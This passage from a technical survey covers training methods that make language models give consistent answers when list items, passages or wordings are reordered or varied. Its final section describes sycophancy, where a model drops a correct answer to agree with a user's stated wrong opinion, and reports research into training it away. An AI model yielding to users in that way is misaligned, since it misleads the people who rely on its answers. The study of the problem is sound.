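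The reward worked better when combined with the shared average. Adding it to a model that already had the shared average raised consistency on all seven tests and accuracy on six. But on RewardBench, where the full method raised Llama's consistency by 5.8 points over ordinary GRPO, most of the gain came from agreed errors: pairs judged wrongly in both orders accounted for 5.0 points, and pairs judged correctly in both accounted for 0.8.

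### When the majority is wrong

The reward formula explains how this can happen. Suppose the most common answer to a multiple-choice question is wrong. A correct answer then earns $1 - \lambda$, while an answer that matches the majority earns $\lambda - 1$. The correct answer earns more when $\lambda < 1$, both earn zero when $\lambda = 1$, and the wrong answer earns more when $\lambda > 1$. The paper does not work out this case, and the calculation leaves out the length and format rewards.

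The reward therefore stops distinguishing the two exactly at the default. If the 40 answers include only the correct option and one wrong option, and most are wrong, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The effect can be worse if other wrong answers also appear. Suppose 12 answers are correct, 20 give the same wrong option and 8 are spread over the other two. The table shows the credit for each answer after the program subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation.

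| λ | Correct (12 answers) | Most common error (20) | Other errors (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.53 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | −0.14 | −1.57 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −2.00 |
| 2 | −0.38 | 0.90 | −1.66 |

At the default setting, the most common error gets the same positive credit as the correct answer. Training reinforces the error more because it appears 20 times, while the correct answer appears 12 times. At $\lambda = 2$, training makes the correct answer less likely.

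Wrong majorities are common enough to matter. When one of the six language models tested by Song and colleagues gave the same answer in all eight orders, that answer was wrong 17.8% to 21.5% of the time. PA-GRPO's data filter removes questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer in every order tried, but it keeps those on which a wrong answer was only the most common.

A method that involves no training also tends to reinforce the answer a model already favours. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* combined a model's probabilities for each option in one order and its reversal. This raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions with a consistently wrong answer by 6.2 points. In about nine in ten of these new cases, the wrong answer was the option the model had already chosen most often.

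PA-GRPO's developers tested three values of $\lambda$ on Llama, and the results only partly support the calculation. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy on all seven tests, by 0.3 to 1.5 points, while consistency rose on only three. On GPQA, consistency rose from 57.2% to 58.0% and accuracy fell from 32.1% to 31.4%. The accuracy losses are in the predicted direction but small, perhaps because the majority was right on most training questions. However, $\lambda = 0.5$, which should be safer, gave lower accuracy than $\lambda = 1$ on four tests and higher accuracy on only two.

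A reward can also be designed so that a model gets no credit for verdicts that agree but are wrong. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judge models at Meta with a reward of 1 only if the verdict was correct in both orders.

For judging, PA-GRPO at $\lambda = 1$ turns out to have nearly the same aim. Let $a$ be the probability that the judge is right in one order and $b$ the probability in the other. The expected reward for an answer in the first order is

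$$(2a-1) + \lambda\,(2a-1)(2b-1)$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this equals $2b(2a-1)$, which rises with $a$ at a rate of $4b$. J1's expected reward is $ab$, which rises with $a$ at a rate of $b$. Both methods therefore push the model to be right in both orders, differing only in scale and in a small effect of the shared average. At $\lambda = 2$ the rate becomes $2(4b-1)$, which is negative when $b$ is below 25%. Training then pushes the model towards the wrong answer in one order because the model is usually wrong in the other.

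J1 rewards a judge only when it is right in both orders, but its results show that withholding the reward for agreed errors does not prevent them. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge trained on both orders, adding this reward raised worst-order accuracy on JudgeBench from 42.0% to 45.4% and cut flips from 27.7% to 26.0%. On a second test, PPE Correctness, flips fell by 8.1 points, of which 4.8 became right in both orders and 3.3 became wrong in both. A judge that is right in only one order also gets no reward, so becoming wrong in both does not reduce its reward.

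Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores one response at a time, so the order of the responses cannot affect its scores. At the same size as the pairwise judge, its worst-order accuracy on JudgeBench was 57.7%, and it gave tied scores to 8.0% of pairs. Its advantage on JudgeBench disappeared at 70 billion parameters, where both kinds of judge scored 60.0%.

### Changing the order or the letters alone

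PA-GRPO always keeps the letters in their usual order during training, so an option's position and letter change together. Its developers also tested the trained Llama model by changing only the labels or only the order. The table reports consistency.

| Test set | Label-only | Order-only | Ordinary reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 79.0% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| PreferenceBench | 62.8% | 66.9% | 87.2% |
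| MT-Bench | 92.2% | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 95.6% | 91.9% | 92.9% |

On JudgeBench, the model gave the same verdict on 45.5% of pairs when the order changed and each response kept its letter, 12.8 points fewer than with the reordering used in training. On PreferenceBench, consistency dropped by more than 20 points in both unfamiliar tests, and accuracy fell from 86.2% to about 75%. This suggests that what the model learned was partly how to handle the rearrangements it had trained on, rather than to ignore order in general.

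This could happen, for example, if two biases cancel. A judge might favour the letter A and, equally strongly, the second position. If A comes first in every training prompt, the two biases offset each other and the verdict stays the same when the responses are swapped. But if a prompt lists B first and A second, both biases favour the same response. Zheng and colleagues suspected this kind of cancellation in some Llama 2 models, where removing the letters slightly increased bias on two test sets.

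The evidence is limited because the developers did not run these tests on the untrained model or the one trained with ordinary GRPO. The weakness may have existed before training, and a list that starts with B is unusual enough that it could cause errors in any model. On the other three test sets in the table, the order-only result was within 3 points of the ordinary one. Training on prompts that vary letters and positions independently would test whether the gap on JudgeBench and PreferenceBench can be closed, but it would require more versions of each question.

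## Learning from the majority answer across orders and wordings

Developers who train a model for consistency must choose which output the others should match. CORD relied on a search engine's ranking and on correct answers, and PA-GRPO combined its agreement reward with a reward for correct answers. Developers without a trusted ordering or labels can instead run the model on several versions of an input and train it as if its most common answer were correct.

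### A vote among five orders

Suppose a model answers two questions in five orders each, and each question has two options. The table shows the probability it gives to the correct option.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Majority | Average of all orders | Average of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | right | 0.6 | 0.8 |
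| Second question | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Training on the majority answer pushes the model's answers in orders 4 and 5 towards its answer in the other three. If this succeeds, the model answers the first question correctly in all five orders and the second incorrectly in all five. Accuracy over the ten answers stays at 50%, while the agreement rate rises from 60% to 100%. The second row is the first with the two options swapped, so a loss that uses no labels has the same value for both questions.

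Adding more orders helps only with part of this problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that train on the majority of their own repeated answers to one prompt. They separate two errors: the model may favour a wrong answer, or a small sample of votes may miss the answer it favours. With two possible answers, $m$ independent votes and a probability $\rho$ that each vote is right, the chance of the second error is at most

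$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

Increasing the number of sampled orders, $m$, quickly reduces the chance that their majority answer differs from the majority over all orders, but it does not help when the majority over all orders is wrong. If 60% of orders give the right answer, a majority of five randomly drawn orders is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 51 is right about 93% of the time. If only 40% of orders give the right answer, the figures are 32% and about 7%.

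*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. It also describes a feedback loop in which training on a wrong majority makes that answer more frequent, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Wang and colleagues add that a wrong but decisive majority can look highly reliable, and that developers generally cannot detect it without outside supervision. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists remedies, including checking answers with outside tools and giving more weight to confident votes.

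### Matching the confident majority

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) uses confidence to decide which majority answers to train on. It varies the wording of prompts, not the order of items, so its results apply to order sensitivity only by analogy. Each input appears in $V$ versions, between 4 and 15 depending on the dataset. If the model gives the same answer $c^*$ to more than half of them, that answer becomes the training label. Otherwise the method skips the example.

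The method then divides the versions into two groups. The consensus group $T$ contains the majority versions with the largest margins between $c^*$ and the next most likely answer, up to a set number. The other group, $S$, contains everything else, including any less confident versions that also chose $c^*$. The loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lambda}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} -\log p_v(c^*) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{JS}\big(\{p_t\}_{t\in T}\big) \;+\; \frac{w}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_s\,\|\,\bar p_T\big)$$

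where $p_v$ is the model's prediction for version $v$ and $\bar p_T$ is the average prediction in the consensus group. The first term is an ordinary label loss with the majority answer in place of the correct one. The second reduces disagreement within the consensus group, and the third pulls the other versions towards it. The weight $w$ grows with the gap between the two groups. When every version confidently gives the same answer, the third term disappears.

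With orders 1 to 3 as the consensus group, the two questions above both have a first term of 0.64 (at $\lambda = 1$), a JS divergence of 0.02 and an average KL divergence of 0.61. (The real method computes the divergences over the tokens of the answer.)

Hejabi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on eleven classification datasets. They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen versions get the same answer. This is stricter than the agreement rate, so a three-to-two split scores 40% instead of 60%. They measured accuracy with F1, which penalises both false detections and missed cases.

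| Training method | Change in agreement | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise penalty (swarm distillation) | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| Majority label only | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| Full method | +11.6 | +8.9 |

Swarm distillation (2022) uses no labels and penalises the KL divergence between the model's predictions on pairs of versions. Hejabi and colleagues prove that this pulls the prediction for every version towards the average across versions, which would be 0.6 and 0.4 in the example. Swarm distillation barely changed F1 and did not raise agreement. In their own method, nearly all the benefit comes from the majority label, while the two divergence terms add about half a point of F1 and do not raise agreement. Their method is therefore close to plain augmentation with the majority answer as the label.

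### Does the model have to be mostly right?

The next table compares the model's average F1 before training with the F1 of its majority answers, then gives the changes after training with the full method.

| Dataset and task | F1 before | F1 of the majority | Change in F1 | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1, implication | 39.2 | 66.9 | +19.2 | +26.6 |
| ANLI R2, implication | 32.3 | 69.3 | +7.3 | +14.8 |
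| ANLI R3, implication | 31.0 | 59.3 | +4.8 | +15.8 |
| CB, implication | 31.7 | 35.8 | +0.1 | +3.5 |
| RTE, implication | 77.9 | 83.1 | +3.7 | +8.3 |
| COPA, cause or effect | 81.7 | 92.8 | +9.1 | +9.2 |
| HellaSwag, next event | 35.4 | 37.8 | +34.9 | +26.1 |
| StoryCloze, story ending | 85.4 | 89.2 | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| WSC, pronoun reference | 42.4 | 38.7 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| WinoGrande, filling a blank | 54.4 | 57.6 | +10.6 | +8.4 |
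| WiC, same word sense | 11.5 | 1.2 | −1.5 | +2.0 |

A high starting score was not necessary for improvement, since the two largest gains came on datasets where F1 began below 40. F1 rose on all nine datasets where the majority answer did better than a typical single version, and fell on the two where it did not. The evidence for CB and WSC is weak, because their test sets have only 57 and 104 items and the changes in F1 are smaller than a change in one answer would cause. The majority scores also come from separate validation data.

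The quality of the majority answers does not predict the size of the gain. HellaSwag contributes over a third of the total improvement, and without it the average gain in F1 falls from 8.9 to 6.3 points. Yet its majority answers scored only 37.8, while the trained model scored 70.3. A model can do better than its labels if their errors follow no pattern and largely cancel out over thousands of examples, but Hejabi and colleagues do not test this explanation.

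Requiring a majority gives little protection against wrong answers. On WiC, 99.6% of validation examples had a strict majority answer, but those answers had an F1 of 1.2, which suggests that the model almost always said the two senses were different. With two possible answers and an odd number of versions, one answer always has a majority, so the method never skips an example. Confidence doesn't solve the problem either, because a model can be confidently wrong.

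Hejabi and colleagues also chose the settings separately for each dataset and kept the checkpoint with the highest F1 on labelled validation data. This safeguard, which requires labels, could stop training before a wrong majority did much damage, so the small losses on WSC and WiC probably understate the risk of training without labels. A developer with a small labelled sample could check before training whether the majority answer is more accurate than the answer to a typical single version of the prompt.

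Some of what the models learned carried over to other datasets. Hejabi and colleagues tested models trained on each of eight datasets on the other ten. They left out the models trained on CB, WSC and WiC because their results were weak. F1 rose in 74 of the 80 combinations, by 7.6 points on average, compared with 12.5 points on the datasets the models had trained on. Training on some of the wordings also improved F1 and agreement on wordings the models had not seen.

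### Letting the correct answer choose

An older method uses reference answers to address the risk of a wrong majority. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned models on paraphrased instructions paired with the same response. Each model then answered several paraphrases of each task and scored its own responses, with the reference answer in the scoring prompt. Further training favoured the responses it had scored as correct.

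The two stages raised Vicuna-13B's pairwise agreement from 79.6% to 83.9%, slightly above GPT-4's 83.0%. But the second stage contributed only 1.2 points of that gain, and it depended on a competent scorer. When the original Vicuna did the scoring instead of the fine-tuned one, ROUGE-L dropped to 38.8, below the 40.1 the model had reached after the first stage.

*Stable-RAG* applies a similar idea to the order of retrieved passages:

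1. For each training question, a program puts the top five passages in all 120 orders. The model reads each prompt, and the program saves the final-layer vector of the last token before the answer.
2. Spectral clustering, which groups items using a graph of their similarities, divides the 120 vectors into at least two clusters.
3. The model writes out an answer only for the vector nearest the centre of each cluster.
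4. The program compares these answers with the correct one and chooses a preferred and a rejected answer.
5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the original model.

Clustering works because orders that lead to the same answer tend to produce similar vectors. When the developers used each cluster's central answer to predict the answers of all its members, the F1 score was 83.9 for Llama-3-8B and 87.6 for Qwen3-8B.

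Labels enter at the fourth step:

| Answers across orders | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| All right | not used | not used |
| Some right, some wrong | most common right answer | most common wrong answer |
| All wrong, correct answer in the passages | correct answer | "I don't know" |
| All wrong, correct answer not in the passages | "I don't know" | most common wrong answer |

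The majority answer therefore never determines the training target. On the second question in the opening example, this method would train the model to prefer the right answer, although only two of the five orders produced it, whereas Hejabi and colleagues' method would train the model on the wrong one. The protection is less direct when every order produces a wrong answer but the passages contain the right one, because training then favours the correct answer over "I don't know" and does not directly make the wrong answer less likely.

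### Accuracy and stability with Stable-RAG

The developers tested two models on three question-answering datasets (NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA), with passages from two search systems. They counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer. The table shows averages across the six combinations.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45.7% | 48.1% |
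| ATM, the most accurate rival | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Stable-RAG | 52.3% | 50.3% |
| Stable-RAG, with all 120 answers written out | 52.9% | 51.1% |

Standard DPO, which contrasts correct answers with sampled wrong ones, accounts for most of Llama's 6.7-point improvement. It reached 50.3%, and the order-based method added about 2 points to that. On HotpotQA with one of the search systems, the order-based method did worse than standard DPO. Longer answers may also have helped, because they are more likely to contain the reference answer. After DPO, one response changed from "1913" to "introduced in April 1913". Word-overlap F1, which penalises extra words, rose by 4.4 points.

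Stable-RAG was about as stable as Pos2Distill, a method that trains a model to do as well with evidence in unfavourable positions as in favourable ones. Shuffling the passages lowered Llama's accuracy by 0.3 to 1.4 points after Stable-RAG training and by 0.6 to 1.0 points after Pos2Distill. The developers also fixed the relevant passage in one position and measured how often reordering the others led to a wrong answer. With the relevant passage first, the rate was 50.8% for the untrained model, 29.5% for Pos2Distill and 28.3% for Stable-RAG. With the relevant passage last, the rates were 84.4%, 73.2% and 73.0%. As defined, this measure does not exclude questions that the model gets wrong in every order, so some of the decrease may reflect higher accuracy rather than lower sensitivity to order.

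The developers report that the benefits carried over when they trained on passages from one search system and tested on passages from the other, and when they tested with a different number of passages than the five used in training. Training is harder to extend to longer lists because, although clustering cuts the number of answers to write and check to about a third, the model still has to read every order.

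Stable-RAG improved Llama even where most of its initial answers were wrong. With one of the search systems, accuracy rose by 7.4 to 8.2 points on all three datasets, although initial accuracy ranged from 31% on HotpotQA to 64% on TriviaQA. But the gains depended on questions that the model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Training only on these mixed questions raised average accuracy with that search system from 45.1% to 52.0%, and adding the other two kinds of question brought it to 53.0%. Training without the mixed questions left accuracy at 42.5%, lower than before training.

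## Models built to ignore order

A consistency penalty makes a model less likely to change its answer when list items are reordered, but it does not guarantee the same answer. The main alternative is to alter the model's computation so that it ignores the order of the items. Position affects the output through the position encoding and the causal mask, so both have to change.

### How Set-Based Prompting works

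McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, introduced Set-Based Prompting, which works on an already trained model. Developers mark where each item in a list begins and ends, and the program makes two changes:

1. Every item starts at the same position number. If a question occupies positions 1 to 20, the first token of each answer option gets position 21, the second gets 22, and so on. The text after the list continues from the end of the longest option.
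2. The tokens of an item can draw on the text before the list and on earlier tokens of the same item, but not on other items. The text after the list can draw on everything before it.

Suppose a prompt has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the list consists of B and C:

| Token | Position number | Can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | A |
| B | 2 | A and B |
| C | 2 | A and C |
| D | 3 | A, B, C and D |

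In an ordinary prompt, C would have position 3 and D position 4, and C could also draw on B.

### Why the output cannot change

Attention computes a weighted average. For token $i$ it is

$$z_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in V(i)} e^{s_{ij}}\,v_j}{\sum_{j\in V(i)} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

where $V(i)$ is the set of tokens that $i$ can draw on, $v_j$ is the content of token $j$, and the score $s_{ij}$ depends only on the two tokens' vectors and position numbers. A sum is the same whatever order its terms come in, so swapping two items can change $z_i$ only by changing $V(i)$ or one of the terms. That leaves three cases to check:

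- Tokens before the list draw on nothing in it.
- Tokens inside an item draw on the same text, with the same position numbers, wherever the item stands.
- Tokens after the list draw on all the items. The terms are the same as before, only added in a different order.

The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so every token leaves the first layer with the same vector as before the swap. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the one from which the model computes its answer.

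The proof does not depend on the model's weights, so the result holds whatever data the model is trained on. Kinder, Edman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Positional Overload* with essentially the same design, which they call set encoding. They fine-tuned four models on MMLU questions whose correct option always came first. The ordinary versions learned to pick the first option almost every time, which gave 25% accuracy on balanced questions. With set encoding, the biased data did not affect accuracy.

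The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so adding the same numbers in another order can give a slightly different total. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) measured the effect with LLaVA, a model that accepts images and text. They tested it on 75 questions, with the options in all 24 orders. The unmodified model gave the same answer in every order on 49% of the questions. With shared positions and blocked attention, the figure was 93% with 16-bit numbers and 100% with 32-bit numbers.

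### The cost of an unfamiliar format

McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three reasons why accuracy might fall. The model was never originally trained on several passages at the same position. Because attention between items is blocked, it cannot compare them until it reaches the text after the list. It also does less computation.

They tested eight models on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and on MMLU. On CommonsenseQA, for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy with Set-Based Prompting fell between the share of questions the model got right in both of two orders and the share it got right in at least one. This test is lenient because that range is wide. They also ran a stricter test on some of the models, using all 24 orders of the MMLU options. With Set-Based Prompting, the Llama 2 models scored about as well as they did in a typical order, or better,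 but Llama 3 scored about as low as it did in its worst order.

The losses can be larger when a model has to combine items. Kinder and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B multi-document questions from HotpotQA. For prompts that fit its normal length limit, accuracy fell from 45% to 17% with set encoding. They also tested Phi-3-mini on natural language inference with three worked examples. It scored 74% to 78% depending on the order of the examples, and 70% when set encoding removed their order.

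A stranger failure involved a list of an apple, a potato and a tomato. When asked for the three items, Llama 3 answered that there was only one, the potato. It still confirmed that the apple and the tomato were in the list when asked about each by name.

### Training on the new format

Fine-tuning recovers much of this loss. After Kinder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on HotpotQA, it scored 47% with set encoding and 53% without. On MMLU, fine-tuned models did about equally well with and without set encoding.

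Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained two Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, one of them tuned for chat, on about 12,000 MMLU questions in the set-based format. They compared the ordinary label loss with a margin loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\; m-(p-\max_k n_k)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, $n_k$ is the same quantity for wrong answer $k$, and the margin $m$ is 1. If $p$ is −0.5 and the best wrong answer has $n_k$ = −0.8, the gap is 0.3 and the loss is 0.7. The loss is zero once the gap is at least 1. At a gap of 1, the correct answer's tokens are typically about 2.7 times as probable as those of the best wrong answer.

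The margin loss raised accuracy on MMLU and on two benchmarks the models had not trained on, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. On all three, both models scored higher in the set-based format after training than they had in the ordinary format before training, even though the earlier scores gave credit for a right answer in either of two orders. The label loss lowered accuracy, which Brown and McIlroy attribute to its lack of a direct penalty for wrong answers that are nearly as probable as the right one.

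The MMLU result measures accuracy on the training questions, so the other two tests are better evidence. Those tests also compare a trained model with an untrained one. Models trained on ordinary prompts did worse in the set-based format, but Brown and McIlroy do not report how those models did on ordinary prompts. A developer would need that result to choose between the two formats.

General language ability hardly suffered. The base model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose from 12.66 to 12.76, compared with 12.81 after ordinary fine-tuning. The chat model's fell from 17.04 to 15.36, which may mean that training undid some of its chat tuning. But when the researchers split a financial report into four unordered parts, the chat model's summaries were much worse than with an ordinary prompt, and fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions did not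 help.

Egressy and Stühmer did compare their model, Set-LLM, with ordinary fine-tuning on ordinary prompts. Set-LLM also gives items shared positions and blocks attention between them, but it lifts the causal mask elsewhere in the prompt. They point out that without the attention block, a model could not distinguish "Paris is great, London is awful" from "Paris is awful, London is great", because the position numbers do not show which words belong together. Adding the block raised Gemma 2B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 51.3% to 57.8%. The ordinary fine-tuned model averaged 55.2% and scored 23.7% in the worst order.

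Preliminary training on about 10,000 general instructions raised Set-LLM's score to 65.0% but the ordinary model's average only to 56.3%. This suggests that much of the accuracy lost with the format comes from the model's unfamiliarity with it. Across five models and four tests, Set-LLM had higher average accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning in 18 of 20 cases and higher worst-order accuracy in all 20. It also beat a majority vote over the orders in 16. Egressy and Stühmer conclude that no trade-off is necessary, but all four tests are multiple-choice, and the remaining gap on HotpotQA suggests that tasks that combine several documents are harder.

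### Distillation for images and text

Cheng and colleagues applied shared positions to four kinds of reordering in models that accept images: moving answer options, moving images, swapping an image with its question, and moving worked examples that each contain an image and text.

When the image and the question were swapped, blocking attention between them lowered average accuracy by 6.5 to 23.5 points in all six combinations of model and dataset, because the model could not relate the two until the end of the prompt. The remedy was to let the image and the question attend to each other in both directions. The proof still holds, since it requires only that the model treat the items alike. On one dataset, this change raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 56.5% to 79.9%, compared with 79.3% for the unmodified model.

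To recover accuracy, they used distillation, which trains one model to match another's output probabilities. The teacher is the unmodified model, frozen, with each question in its original order. The student is a copy with shared positions. Training minimises the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities for the answer options to the student's, and changes only small LoRA matrices in the attention layers. Training used about 1,600 questions, and the loss includes neither correct answers nor any comparison between orders. When the answer options share positions, the student cannot learn the teacher's preference for one place in the list, because it has no information about which option came first. The student trained for swaps of image and question still receives the options in order, so it can learn that preference.

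The table gives average accuracy and worst-order accuracy over eight test settings. A majority vote has only one figure because it gives the same answer for every order.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 57.1 / 44.3 | 66.4 / 56.6 | 66.3 / 58.9 |
| Majority vote over all orders | 56.9 | 67.2 | 65.8 |
| Shared positions, no training | 53.5 / 53.0 | 69.5 / 68.3 | 67.1 / 66.2 |
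| Shared positions, supervised fine-tuning | 54.5 / 54.0 | 68.8 / 67.9 | 66.3 / 65.0 |
| Shared positions, distillation | 56.4 / 55.9 | 72.4 / 71.6 | 69.7 / 69.2 |

Distillation beat supervised fine-tuning on all three models. As in Brown and McIlroy's experiments, training with the ordinary label loss adapted the models poorly to the format, and two of them did slightly worse than with no training. The comparison is somewhat uneven because supervised fine-tuning changed every weight in the language model and made only about a quarter as many updates.

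Cheng and colleagues also put the items in random order during supervised fine-tuning. This shuffling adds almost nothing, because a model with shared positions already ignores the order. A test of shuffled augmentation would need to shuffle the data for an unmodified model. They did not test that or a consistency penalty.

InternVL's 3.4-point gain in average accuracy over the unmodified model comes almost entirely from one set of 153 questions comparing two book covers, where accuracy rose from 52.9% to 80.4%. Over the other seven settings, the average change was close to zero.

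Averaged over all models and settings, the share of questions with the same answer in every order rose from 73.2% to 98.2%. Worst-order accuracy rose from 53.3% to 65.6%, so the share with the same wrong answer in every order must have risen from about 20% to about 33%. Roughly half of the added agreement was on wrong answers, similar to the result with agreement rewards for judges.

### Guarantee and penalty compared

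None of these experiments compares a model guaranteed to ignore order with one trained using a consistency penalty on the same task, but separate results show how much sensitivity each leaves. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, trained Qwen3-4B to grade passages for relevance, 20 to a prompt. They penalised the variance of each passage's score between two orders, and added this penalty to the squared error against target scores from the model before this training. The table shows ranking quality, the overlap between the sets of passages that pass a fixed threshold under two orders, and, from a separate question-answering test, how often a second model's answer changes when it reads the five highest-scoring passages.

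| Training | Ranking quality (nDCG@10) | Overlap of passages kept | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 0.449 | 0.656 | 17.7% |
| Target scores averaged over ten orders | 0.455 | 0.743 | 14.9% |
| Shuffled augmentation | 0.455 | 0.760 | 16.2% |
| Consistency penalty | 0.459 | 0.835 | 12.5% |

The penalty reduced order sensitivity more than shuffled augmentation did, without reducing quality. It did not eliminate the sensitivity, since an order-insensitive model would have an overlap of 1 and no changed answers. Frohmann and colleagues therefore describe the effect as "attenuation rather than invariance".

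Changing the architecture comes much closer to removing order sensitivity. In *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, Amit (2026) trained three decision models in which the options shared positions and could not attend to each other. Flip rates fell from 7–18% to 0.1–1.2%, and accuracy on the main test rose by 0.3 to 3.1 points. Both changes were necessary. For Gemma 3 1B, the flip rate was 8.3% with ordinary attention, 3.8% with the attention block alone and 12.2% with shared positions alone. Leaving shuffled orders out of training made no difference to stability, and the flip rate was 0.04%.

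The more accurate approach depends on whether the items need to be compared. Amit found that ordinary attention did better on some questions with two options and some with many. Frohmann and colleagues found that grading ten passages together instead of one at a time improved ranking quality by 0.043 on questions that draw on several documents, but made no measurable difference on ordinary passage relevance. Blocked attention restricts the exchange of information between passages, which a penalty leaves intact.

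Guaranteeing that a model ignores order requires marking the items in every prompt and having access to the model's internals, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. With a penalty, developers need to identify the items only during training, and users can then send ordinary prompts. However, a penalty changes the weights used for every prompt, whereas marks can be left out when order matters, as it does for questions with options such as "all of the above". Kinder and colleagues removed 6.5% of MMLU questions for such reasons. The guarantee fails if the options are lettered or numbered, because the labels stay in place when the options move.

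Marking all retrieved passages as one set discards a trusted ordering completely. In the earlier example of two dates for a bridge, the model would have to guess. CORD's partial shuffle limits this loss during training, and a model built to ignore order could do something similar by keeping the top few passages in order and marking only the rest as a set. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried a related compromise with ten documents, one of which held the answer. They joined neighbouring documents into larger items, which kept the order within each item, and found that a few large items worked better than ten separate ones.

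Developers could also write each passage's search rank into its text, which would serve the same purpose as the relevance scores in OpenDecoder. Unlike an option letter, the rank would move with the passage, so the output would still be the same for every order.

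## Biasing cues in the prompt: the clean prompt as the trusted version

A user's opinion can change a model's answer, much as reordering a list can. Suppose someone asks which planet is the largest and adds, "I think it's Saturn." The correct answer is still Jupiter, but a model may switch to Saturn, a tendency called sycophancy.

Two orders of a list are often equally good, but a question without an added opinion is usually a better prompt than the same question with one, because the opinion can sway the model. Developers can therefore use the model's response to the question alone, called the clean prompt, as the training target for its response when the opinion is present, but not the reverse.

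### Matching the response

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the simplest version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The model first responds to the clean prompt $x$. Developers then add a biasing cue, which gives a second prompt $x'$, and fine-tune the model to produce the earlier response $y$ to it:

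$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\,\cdot \mid x)$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the weights before this training and $\theta$ are the weights being trained. The formula is the ordinary label loss with the model's own response in place of the correct one. Averaged over many sampled responses, it equals the KL divergence from the clean predictions to the cued ones, plus a constant. BCT is therefore a one-way consistency penalty that doesn't require correct answers.

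Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 prompts in which the user suggested an answer. They chose the suggestion at random, so it was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to reject whatever the user proposed. They also trained a control model on its own responses to clean prompts.

They then tested the models on new questions with the same cue and with eight other biases. For most of these biases, they measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. For the follow-up question and the order of two answers, they measured how often the model changed its answer.

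| Source of bias | Original model | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two answers being compared | 51% | 48% | 49% |
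| Average of all eight unseen biases | 43% | 38% | 27% |

BCT cut the average unseen bias by 37%, compared with 12% for the control. Varying the wording of the user's suggestion in training helped, as the reduction was only 20% with a single phrasing.

The one direct test of whether this training also reduces order sensitivity found that it did not. The model judged which of two answers was better, and it changed its verdict about half the time when the answers were swapped, both before and after training. Chua and colleagues suggest that this bias is harder to remove because the prompt contains no biasing text that the model could learn to ignore. They did not train on swapped pairs, so they tested whether training on biasing cues transfers to order, not whether one-way matching on swapped pairs could reduce order sensitivity.

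### Matching the internal states

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal vectors instead of its responses. They first tested the idea without any training, by recording the vectors that Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, computed for a clean question and substituting them while the model processed the same question with a wrong suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Substituting the vectors at a single layer gave 65%.

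ACT trains the model to produce such vectors by itself:

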